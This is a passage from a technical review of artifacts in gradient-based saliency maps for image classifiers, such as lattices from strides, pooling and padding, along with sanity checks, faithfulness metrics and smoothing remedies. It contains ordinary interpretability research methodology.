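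Researchers may also decide to keep a pattern after tracing it to padding. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual system from video. They found a group of units at the edges of the feature maps that responded strongly to every stimulus, unlike any group in the recordings from mice. When they sampled only from the centre of each map, the group disappeared, and so did a rise in activity that all the stimuli had seemed to cause.

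Bertram and colleagues still kept the edge units in their main analysis, because these units are part of the network's normal operation and leaving them out would misrepresent it. Including them is reasonable when describing a layer, but less so when explaining the network's predictions, because its final stage takes input only from central units.

### When a lattice belongs in the gradient

Likewise, if a network is more sensitive to pixels on a regular lattice than to their neighbours, an accurate gradient map will show the lattice.

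In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues isolate the architecture's contribution by setting every weight in a network to 1 and counting the routes by which each pixel can influence the last convolutional layer. The resulting map had a checkerboard for ResNets, whose strided layers use filters 3 pixels wide at stride 2. VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16, pools over 2 by 2 windows at stride 2, and its map had no checkerboard. Enlarging the pooling windows to 3 by 3 produced one.

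The count map can serve as a reference for a gradient map of the same network. If both show a lattice with the same spacing and bright pixels in the same places, the architecture probably explains the lattice. The match need not be exact, because trained weights can strengthen a lattice, weaken it or move its bright pixels. A match is weaker evidence for maps made with the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, because these methods apply a ReLU to the backward signal.

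Away from the borders, a strided filter gives the same output at every position of a constant image, however unequally it weights neighbouring pixels. Such an image therefore would not reveal the unequal weighting, because the feature maps can be uniform even when the gradient has a strong grid pattern.

### Randomising the weights

The best-known version of the randomisation check comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The experimenter randomises the network's weights layer by layer, from the top down, until no trained weights are left, and makes a new map at each stage. A variant randomises only one layer for each map and leaves the others trained.

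When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 in stages, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed at any stage. The guided backpropagation maps were somewhat less sensitive than in the experiments by Nie and colleagues, where randomising the earliest filters blurred the image. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet.

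Another test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. With guided backpropagation, the map for a handwritten 0 changed somewhat but still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. A viewer might well have accepted this map as an explanation, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

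The result can also depend on how the experimenter compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues tested a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. After they had randomised several blocks of Inception v3, the maps still showed a bird's outline, and their magnitudes still correlated with those in the original maps. But the signed values had lost almost all correlation as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the multiplication puts the photograph into the map. A pixel with the value 0 gives 0 whatever the gradient is. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication makes maps similar regardless of the weights.

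Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can show outlines in the image. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is active. Where the ReLU is active at all nine, this sum is the same for every pixel. Near an edge, the ReLU is active at only some of them, so the sum changes and the edge becomes visible.

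For a lattice, the experimenter should compare spacing and strength separately before and after fully randomising the weights. If the spacing stays the same, training did not produce it. If the strength changes, the trained weights affect how visible the lattice is. Neither result shows whether the lattice comes from the method or the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map that ignores the weights may still contain information about the architecture.

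### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can make a good method fail a sanity check. In a picture of a handwritten digit, everything but the digit is blank, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A network with random weights also responds mainly to the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the method depends fully on the weights.

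They designed tasks in which a trained and an untrained network should use different parts of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from a particular group of five classes. For a network with random weights, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs. For the trained network, it highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label. The gradient did the same, so both methods passed this test.

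This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but not that it explains the choice of class. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks, so the difference could come from lower filters that had stopped responding to irrelevant objects. They also made each map for the correct label. Making one for "banana" from the picture of the espresso and the baboon would show whether the selected class matters. They present example maps but don't measure how much the maps changed.

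Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a method that ignores the network cannot explain it. But they conclude that a carefully designed version of the test may be too easy to pass to help users choose between methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues, 2022) examines randomisation from the top layer down, which has the weakness of leaving activity in the lower layers unchanged. If two channels have activities of 10 and 0.1, and independent Gaussian weights connect them to the class score, the first contributes more unless the second's weight is over a hundred times larger. The first therefore dominates in about 99.4% of random draws. A map that correctly shows each channel's contribution would go on highlighting the same part of the photograph, so some similarity after randomisation does not prove that a method is faulty.

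The order in which layers are randomised can also change the result. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) explains how similar two inputs are to a network by hiding parts of one of them. The paper reports the rank correlation between the original maps and those made after shuffling the network's weights. At the fourth layer, the correlation was 0.02 when shuffling had proceeded from the top, −0.18 when it had proceeded from the bottom, and 0.92 when only that layer's weights were shuffled. Reports of the test should therefore state which layers were randomised and in what order.

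A small change to a method may also be enough for it to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all the classes and removes features that the comparison marks as irrelevant to the chosen class. Two existing methods passed after this change. The paper calls for subtler tests that disturb the network less.

Researchers still use the test but expect less from it. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges the objections to the top-down version and keeps it as a "complementary diagnostic tool". Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one randomisation check, on weights or on labels, and separate measures of faithfulness and stability. They add that a method largely insensitive to the weights cannot by itself support strong claims about a particular network's reasoning.

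### Changing the unit and the photograph

A second test keeps the trained network. The experimenter makes images for several units in the same layer from one photograph, then for one unit from several photographs. The two comparisons are more informative together than separately.

| When the unit changes, the pattern | When the photograph changes, the pattern | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| stays | stays at the same pixels | strides, pooling or padding |
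| stays | follows the new photograph's contours | switches and ReLU masks |
| changes | recurs wherever the unit is strongly active | possibly a learned feature |
| changes | changes without any clear relation to its contents | noise, or several causes together |

Some of the units should respond to different things, because two units that both respond to dogs ought to give similar images. Including a random mixture of units, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did, helps show how much of the image is common to all starting points.

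The test can miss something the network learned if it changes every unit's image in the same way, as when trained filters remove a lawn. The test can also wrongly count noise as a learned feature, because noise changes with the unit but doesn't show what the unit responds to. A pattern is better evidence of a learned feature if it recurs across photographs that excite the unit and is absent from those that don't.

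### Shifting the photograph by a few pixels

Shifting the photograph by less than the network's total stride distinguishes a lattice from a copied outline, because the lattice stays in place while the outline moves with the photograph. The total stride is the product of all the strides between the photograph and the selected layer.

Suppose a visualisation has spots at pixels 0, 8 and 16. If the experimenter moves the photograph 4 pixels to the right, spots that mark something in the photograph should move to 4, 12 and 20, while spots from a lattice should stay where they are. A shift of half the spacing separates the two predictions most clearly. A shift of 8 pixels would not distinguish them, because the moved spots would land on the lattice again.

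Shifting the input by exactly the total stride provides a control. In a network that halves its maps five times, a shift of 32 pixels moves the activity in the last map by one position. Away from the borders, the visualisation for the neighbouring unit should then be a shifted copy of the original one. If it isn't, either padding or a mistake in the software is affecting the result.

For smaller shifts, even the part of the image that depends on the photograph may not move exactly as the photograph does. The pooling windows divide the shifted photograph differently, so some switches change, and the unit's own activity can rise or fall. The missed traffic light is an extreme example, since moving the scene changed whether the detector found the light. The experimenter should record the unit's activity at every shift and avoid comparing images made at very different activity levels.

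The test identifies patterns that belong to the grid, but not their cause. A lattice that stays in place could be an effect of the architecture or an artifact of the method, and lines caused by padding also stay in place.

### Peaks in the frequency spectrum

Faint lattices are easier to find in the image's Fourier transform, where they appear as peaks. A lattice with a spacing of 8 pixels repeats 28 times across an image 224 pixels wide, so it produces a peak at 28 cycles and can produce others at the multiples 56, 84 and 112.

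The peaks indicate which strides to suspect. A lattice with a spacing of 16 pixels has its lowest peak at 14 cycles, and its higher peaks, at multiples of 14, include all the peaks of an 8-pixel lattice. The lowest peak therefore gives the coarsest spacing present, while higher peaks may come from the same lattice or from finer ones. The experimenter can measure a peak's strength by comparing it with the power at neighbouring frequencies.

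Averaging maps from many photographs before computing the spectrum makes the test more sensitive, because textures at unrelated positions mostly cancel while the lattice is in the same place in every map.

When averaging gradient maps over many photographs, the experimenter should average the magnitudes, because a lattice can affect the size of the gradient without affecting its sign. For example, if the values at four neighbouring pixels are 2, −1, −2 and 1, their magnitudes form the lattice 2, 1, 2, 1. Averaging the signed values can hide this lattice because positive and negative values cancel across photographs.

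The photographs themselves can produce a peak. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave a faint grid at the same positions in every file. Resizing the photographs changes the grid's spacing. Shifting them moves the grid, so the shift test can distinguish it from a lattice made by the network.

A spectrum without peaks doesn't rule out artifacts. Max-pooling switches scatter values irregularly, which spreads their power over many frequencies, and a copied outline has no fixed spacing.

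### Replacing max pooling

An experimenter can test whether repeated spots come from max pooling by replacing it with average pooling, retraining the network and making the images again. Max pooling was probably involved if the spots disappear, but strided convolutions are a more likely cause if they remain.

Average pooling treats all pixels equally when its windows are 2 by 2 and don't overlap. The 3 by 3 windows at stride 2 in Zeiler and Fergus's network overlap unevenly, so average pooling over them produces its own lattice, as the enlarged windows did in VGG19. An experimenter who kept the 3 by 3 windows might therefore wrongly conclude that pooling had nothing to do with the pattern.

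Retraining creates a more serious difficulty, because the new network has different weights and may detect different things. Unit 50 in the new network may have nothing in common with unit 50 in the old one, so the experimenter should compare the strength of the pattern across many units rather than the images of a single unit. The experimenter should also train a second network with max pooling from new random weights, to see how much the images vary when the architecture stays the same.

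With a deconvnet, the experimenter can avoid retraining by changing only the backward step. Spreading each value evenly over its pooling window on the way back leaves the network and its predictions unchanged, so any spots that disappear must have depended on the backward rule. The same change would make a gradient map incorrect, because the true gradient goes only to the maximum in each window.

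### Covering what the image highlights

All the tests so far examine the visualisation. Covering part of the photograph instead tests whether the highlighted region affects the unit. The experimenter covers that region and measures the unit's activity, then repeats the measurement with a patch of the same size over an area the visualisation does not highlight.

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across three photographs. At each position, they recorded the total activity of the fifth-layer feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph, and the network's probability for the correct class. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the deconvnet image, and they concluded that this also validated their other visualisations.

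In the first of the three photographs, the strongest feature map responded most to a Pomeranian's face, and covering the face also lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered but a ball remained visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. In the second photograph, the feature map responded to lettering on a car, while the class probability depended most on a wheel. In the third, the feature map responded to people's faces, but the classifier depended on a dog. In the second and third photographs, a correct image of the strongest feature map would therefore have been a misleading explanation of the predicted class.

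Three successes are also too few to validate a whole collection of images. If only 37% of the visualisations located the right structure, three chosen at random would all succeed about 5% of the time. Zeiler and Fergus don't explain how they chose the three photographs.

The experiment also lacks a simple baseline. A feature map shows roughly where its units are active, so it already gives a rough location for the square. The experiment would show that the deconvnet adds something only if its images predicted the fall in activity better than the positions of the active units do.

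A grey square also adds four edges of its own, which can excite some units. If a photograph contains two similar objects, covering one may leave a unit's activity almost unchanged. The square covers many periods of a fine lattice at once, so it cannot show whether the lattice is real.

Testing a lattice requires much smaller changes to the image. The experimenter can alter one pixel at a time and compare the average size of the change in the unit's activity for pixels on the lattice's bright points and pixels between them. Altering many pixels together could hide the difference, because positive and negative effects would cancel. For the filter (1, 1, 1) at stride 2, changing an even-numbered pixel would have twice the effect of changing an odd-numbered one, so a lattice with its bright points on the even-numbered pixels would reflect a real difference in sensitivity.

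For a true gradient, this result follows from the definition, so the measurement mainly checks the software, but for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation it is a real test. If pixels on the bright points and pixels between them have equal effects, averaged over many positions and photographs, the lattice is an artifact of the method. If pixels on the bright points have larger effects, the architecture or the trained weights contribute to the lattice, and repeating the measurement with random weights can help separate the two.

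## Removing lattices and what is lost

A researcher can remove a lattice by filtering the gradient, averaging over altered copies of the photograph, or changing the backward pass or the network. Each method gives a smoother map, but that map is less accurate if the lattice reflects a real difference in how much the network uses neighbouring pixels. Most studies judge this trade-off with insertion and deletion scores, which a lattice can also affect.

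### Insertion and deletion scores

Both scores use the map only to rank the pixels. For the deletion score, software replaces the photograph's pixels with a constant such as grey, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the network's probability for the class at each step. The score is the average of these probabilities. A lower score is better, because removing the pixels that matter most should make the probability fall quickly. For the insertion score, the software starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness.

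If a lattice is real, smoothing should remove information about which pixels contribute most. Suppose four neighbouring pixels contribute 4, 2, 2 and 1 to a class score of 9, matching the overlap counts for a 3 by 3 filter at stride 2. An accurate map ranks them in that order, but a smoothed map gives them equal values, so the software has to order them at random.

| Map | Average share of the score left during deletion | Average share restored during insertion |
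|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with lattice | 25% | 75% |
| Smoothed | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Smoothing makes both scores worse here, because it hides a true difference between the pixels.

A lattice can also improve the deletion score without revealing anything about the network. Grey dots scattered over a photograph disrupt its texture everywhere, while a single grey patch leaves the rest intact. Muzellec and colleagues tested 1,000 random maps with a single smooth blob in a random place and 1,000 with the blob's pixels scattered over the image.

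| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 |
| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 |

The paper concludes that faithfulness has no apparent bias towards fine or coarse maps. But maps of randomly scattered pixels scored much better at deletion than the blobs, although neither contained any information about the network. The gradient scored only slightly better at deletion than the scattered pixels, and its main advantage was in insertion. A worse deletion score after smoothing is therefore weak evidence that the smoothing removed true information about the network.

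### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues trace much of the gradient's fine variation to pooling and strides, regard it as noise, and remove it with a low-pass filter. The filter converts the gradient into a sum of waves across the image, discards those finer than a cut-off, and converts the rest back into pixels. For example, it turns the row 2, 1, 2, 1 into a constant 1.5.

For each combination of network and method, they try a range of cut-offs, including one that removes nothing, on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and keep the one with the highest average faithfulness. They then measure faithfulness on 1,280 other photographs. The table gives their results for ResNet50. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the photograph, and VarGrad takes the gradient's variance over such copies.

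| Method | Faithfulness without filter | Faithfulness with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

RISE, a method that hides random parts of the photograph many times and needs no gradient, had the best overall score, 0.41. It took 626 seconds for 100 photographs, while the filtered gradient took less than one second.

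When Muzellec and colleagues repeated the test with random noise replacing the missing pixels, filtering improved insertion scores but not deletion scores. The gradient's insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. For guided backpropagation, insertion rose from 0.33 to 0.39 and deletion worsened from 0.05 to 0.07.

The filter helped less on other architectures. On a vision transformer, the gradient's faithfulness rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. This drop is surprising because the options included leaving the gradient unfiltered.

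To test whether the discarded waves carry information, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the network's output changes when the input changes. The filtered gradient predicted almost as well as the original, and much better than a gradient of zeros or one with its values shuffled. How far this result extends depends on the changes they tried, because a low-pass filter preserves the response to broad changes but loses the response to fine ones. For example, if the true gradient at two neighbouring pixels is (2, 1), the filtered one is (1.5, 1.5). Both gradients predict that brightening both pixels by 0.1 will raise the output by 0.3. If only the first pixel is brightened, the output rises by 0.2, but the filtered gradient predicts 0.15.

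The filter also removes fine detail whether or not it belongs to a lattice. In one example, the best cut-off was 10 cycles per image, which on a 224-pixel photograph removes any pattern that repeats more often than about every 22 pixels. That includes lattices with spacings of 2 to 16 pixels, but also any fine structure the network uses, such as the texture of fur.

Filtering does not make a method sensitive to the trained weights either. Muzellec and colleagues repeated the randomisation check on filtered maps, and the methods that had failed before still failed. A filtered guided backpropagation image may have no visible lattice and a better faithfulness score, but it still hardly depends on the class the user selects.

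### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to each, computes their gradients, and averages the results. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain its effect in terms of frequency. Here frequency describes how the network's output varies as a pixel gets brighter or darker, not how a lattice repeats across the image. A high frequency means that the output rises and falls repeatedly within a small range of brightness.

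Suppose one component of the output is the wave a sin(ωx), where x is the pixel's value. Its derivative is aω cos(ωx), so differentiation multiplies its strength by ω and exaggerates fast waves. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the derivative by exp(−ω²σ²/2), which suppresses fast waves. Together, the two steps multiply the wave's strength by

ω exp(−ω²σ²/2).

This factor is largest at ω = 1/σ and falls off on both sides, so SmoothGrad acts as a band-pass filter. More noise moves the band towards lower frequencies, so the map shows a different aspect of the network's behaviour.

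A different noise level can therefore change which pixels rank highest. Suppose the output has slope 3 as pixel A varies within 0.1 of its current value and is flat outside that range, while its slope with respect to pixel B is 1 everywhere.

| Noise level σ | Average gradient, A | Average gradient, B | Average squared gradient, A | Average squared gradient, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.0 | 1 | 9.0 | 1 |
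| 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |

With little noise, pixel A ranks first. With more noise, only about 8% of the copies keep A within its sensitive range, and B ranks first. Neither ranking is wrong, since the first describes slight changes and the second large ones. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can produce such contradictions.

One proposed remedy chooses the noise level whose band best matches the frequencies in the network's output, and the other averages the results over many noise levels. Both make the maps more consistent because the user no longer has to choose a noise level arbitrarily. But averaging requires deciding how much weight to give each noise level, and a single average would not show that A matters for slight changes and B for large ones.

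Averaging over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, is poorly suited to removing the lattice from strided convolutions, because the lattice stays at the same pixels in every copy. Shifting the image, as jitter does in activation maximisation, would move it relative to the lattice, but adding noise does not. Noise can change which position in a pooling window holds the maximum and which ReLU inputs are positive, so it should do more to smooth out the irregular patterns from switches and masks. The results of Muzellec and colleagues support this distinction. SmoothGrad gained more from the low-pass filter than the plain gradient did, so much fine variation must have survived the averaging.

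### Changing the backward pass or the network

Herdt and colleagues try to remove the lattice at its source, the strided convolutions. They compute maps in hidden layers, which they find less noisy than maps at the input and more detailed than maps at the last layer. In ordinary ResNets, however, a strong checkerboard covers these maps, and Herdt and colleagues compare three ways of removing it.

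The simplest method changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution, the software averages the gradient it would normally pass down with copies shifted by one pixel horizontally, vertically and diagonally. In one dimension, 2, 1, 2, 1 and its shifted copy 1, 2, 1, 2 average to 1.5 everywhere. This is equivalent to building the factor H₀ into the filter, so the equal-sum condition holds. The network's predictions stay the same, but the result is no longer the network's gradient. For example, a filter one pixel wide at stride 2 skips every other position, so its correct gradient is 1, 0, 1, 0. The averaged version is ½ everywhere, which gives the skipped positions an influence they don't have through that filter.

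A second method does the averaging in the forward pass. Each strided convolution runs on four shifted copies of its input, and the network uses the mean of the four outputs. The resulting gradient is smooth, but it is correct for the modified network rather than the original. The later layers of the modified network also receive values they were not trained on.

The third method replaces each strided convolution with an unstrided 3 by 3 convolution, bilinear downsampling, and another unstrided 3 by 3 convolution. Herdt and colleagues train this substitute to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Resize-convolution similarly separates resizing from filtering in image generators.

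| Accuracy | ResNet34 | ResNet50 | ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 73.29% | 76.15% | 57.89% |
| With trained substitute | 73.12% | 76.05% | 57.86% |
| With forward averaging | 53.25% | 73.00% | 56.10% |

The substitute's individual predictions are also close to the original's. For ResNet34, the absolute differences in probability, summed over all 1,000 classes, average about 0.095 with the substitute and 0.96 with forward averaging. The largest possible sum is 2.

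Herdt and colleagues measure a map's noise by its total variation, after rescaling the map so that its overall strength doesn't matter. The table compares the three methods using DeepLIFT in hidden layers. The insertion and deletion figures are averages over the three ImageNet networks.

| Method | Reduction in total variation | Change in insertion (positive is better) | Change in deletion (positive is worse) |
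|---|---|---|---|
| Trained substitute | 10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward averaging | 13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward averaging | 17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

Deletion scores worsen as the maps become smoother. Herdt and colleagues suggest that this happens because strided convolutions make the original network rely on some pixels more than others, while the substitute relies on them more evenly. If so, removing a few pixels would damage the original's prediction more quickly. The lattice would then be an effect of the architecture, and smoothing would hide the network's real dependence on certain pixels. This is probably part of the explanation, since strided filters do give neighbouring pixels unequal influence.

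But if that explanation were right, insertion scores should also have worsened, as in the four-pixel example, but they improved slightly for two of the three methods. Scattered pixels' advantage at deletion could explain the difference. Backward averaging gives a cleaner comparison because it leaves the network being explained unchanged. Its results still cannot separate the two explanations, because smoothing removes both the scatter and any true difference between pixels.

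An experiment could distinguish between them by making two versions of a smoothed map, each with a faint lattice added. In the first, the lattice's bright points would fall where the original gradient is strongest on average. In the second, the same lattice would be shifted by one position. The two maps would be equally scattered. If the network relies more on the first set of positions, the first map should have the better deletion score.

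Herdt and colleagues recommend starting with backward averaging, which needs no training, and training a substitute if the maps look useful. In a network that finds tumours in tissue scans, the substitute's maps showed individual cell nuclei that the checkerboard had obscured. Such maps help identify which structures the network uses, but they may not show which pixels it uses, because the substitute may treat neighbouring pixels differently from the original even when their predictions nearly agree.

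### Patch grids in vision transformers

*DAVE* combines a changed backward pass with averaging over altered inputs. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each layer of a vision transformer as

F(X) = L(X)X + B,

where B is a constant and L(X) is a matrix that depends on the input. In an attention layer, for example, the input determines how much each patch draws on the others. The derivative of such a layer has two parts. One is L(X) itself, and the other comes from the change in L as the input changes. DAVE discards the second part.

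The discarded part of the derivative, xL′(x), can be large even when L hardly varies. Suppose F(x) = L(x)x for a number x, with L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). L stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the discarded part is 10x cos(1000x), which swings between about −10 and 10 near x = 1. Discarding it gives a much more stable map, but the map no longer predicts the effect of slight changes in the input. If F(x) = x² instead, then L(x) = x. At x = 3, DAVE's value is 3, while the true rate of change is 6. Multiplying DAVE's value by the input gives the output, 9, so DAVE describes how the layer produces its output from the current input, not how the output would change if the input did.

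The result still contains a grid from the patch embedding and the attention layers. To suppress it, the software rotates the photograph by up to 20 degrees in either direction, adds slight noise, computes a map, and rotates the map back. It averages 50 of these maps, which blurs the grid because the object stays in the same place while the grid's angle varies. The grid may survive near the centre, where rotation moves points very little. At 20 degrees, a point 10 pixels from the centre moves about 3.5 pixels, much less than the 16-pixel width of a patch.

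Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns they suppress contribute to the model's behaviour. They remove these patterns because they are much the same for every photograph and so help little in explaining a particular prediction. Removing them is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves out part of how the network treats pixels in general.

DAVE's maps locate objects well. On DeiT-III, a vision transformer, the map's highest point fell on the object in 65.76% of cases, compared with 53.84% for the best competing method. The share of the map's brightness inside the object's box was 82.43%, slightly above the best competitor's 81.94%. On ViT-B, another transformer, DAVE's share was 78.60%, below the best competitor's 80.82%. The deletion test used for DAVE removes the least important pixels first, so a higher curve is better and the results are not comparable with the deletion scores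 above. DAVE also multiplies its result by the input, which can make a map resemble the photograph whatever the network's weights are.

### Tuning a method on its own score

Insertion and deletion scores are weaker evidence for a method tuned to improve them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents a method, Ra-NEM, that optimises them directly. Ra-NEM trains a second network to rank the pixels of a photograph. At each training step, it keeps a random number of the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise. The training rewards rankings that preserve the classifier's probability for its original answer.

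Ra-NEM had the highest faithfulness on three of four classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.395 against 0.532 for RISE. Its scores also depended on how the test replaced missing pixels. On ConvNeXt, they ranged from 0.261 with blur to 0.466 with black. Ra-NEM's ranking of pixels does not show how much each pixel contributes, because only the order affects the training.

Møller and colleagues also test the low-pass filter of Muzellec and colleagues. They report that it raises faithfulness from 0.374 to 0.407 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.294 to 0.308 for the gradient, compared with 0.607 for Ra-NEM. They label all these scores as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered scores match their averages over four classifiers. Ra-NEM's average over the same four is 0.494, so its lead over the filtered methods is probably smaller than reported.

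The frequency-based method in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on this kind of tuning. It divides the photograph itself into coarse and fine waves and disturbs each band separately. It weights the coarse band by α and the fine band by 1 − α, then accumulates gradients while changing the photograph step by step towards a different classification. The best α for insertion was 0.7 for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for VGG16 and ViT-B/16, but 0.4 for Inception v3 and 0.1 for MaxViT-T, which is a transformer like ViT-B/16.

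Two of the five networks therefore did best with the fine band emphasised, which a low-pass filter cannot do. This is a reason not to assume that fine detail is always noise, but it doesn't show that the fine detail in a gradient map is informative, because the method changes the photograph's frequencies, not the map's.

Yavari and colleagues then chose α automatically for each photograph, using a quick version of the insertion score. The full insertion score rose on all five networks, but localisation improved in only three of ten comparisons and worsened in one. On Inception v3, insertion rose from 0.531 to 0.554 while the share of brightness inside the object's box fell from 76.5% to 75.7%. They advise checking any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure. The same advice applies to the low-pass filter, because Muzellec and colleagues choose its cut-off using the score they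 report, although they use separate photographs to choose it.

### Matching the remedy to the question

The low-pass filter is usually enough to produce a readable picture, and backward averaging works well for maps in hidden layers. Both take little extra time and leave the network unchanged. The smoothed picture should appear beside the original map, with the cut-off or noise level stated, so that viewers can see what the smoothing removed. In deconvnet and guided backpropagation images, smoothing may remove the lattice but leave a blurred copy of the photograph's outlines, and the result can look more convincing than the original map.

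To compare localisation scores fairly, researchers should filter every map in the same way, including the baselines. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the filter rather than the method. Researchers should also choose the cut-off on photographs that are not used for scoring. If a method's advantage disappears when all the maps are equally smooth, the advantage came from the smoothness.

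The unsmoothed gradient, with its signs and lattice intact, is the right starting point for a faithful account of which pixels the network uses. It is accurate only for small changes to the pixels, so claims about larger changes need direct tests. A researcher can remove the lattice by redesigning the strided layers and retraining, but the resulting maps then describe the new network.
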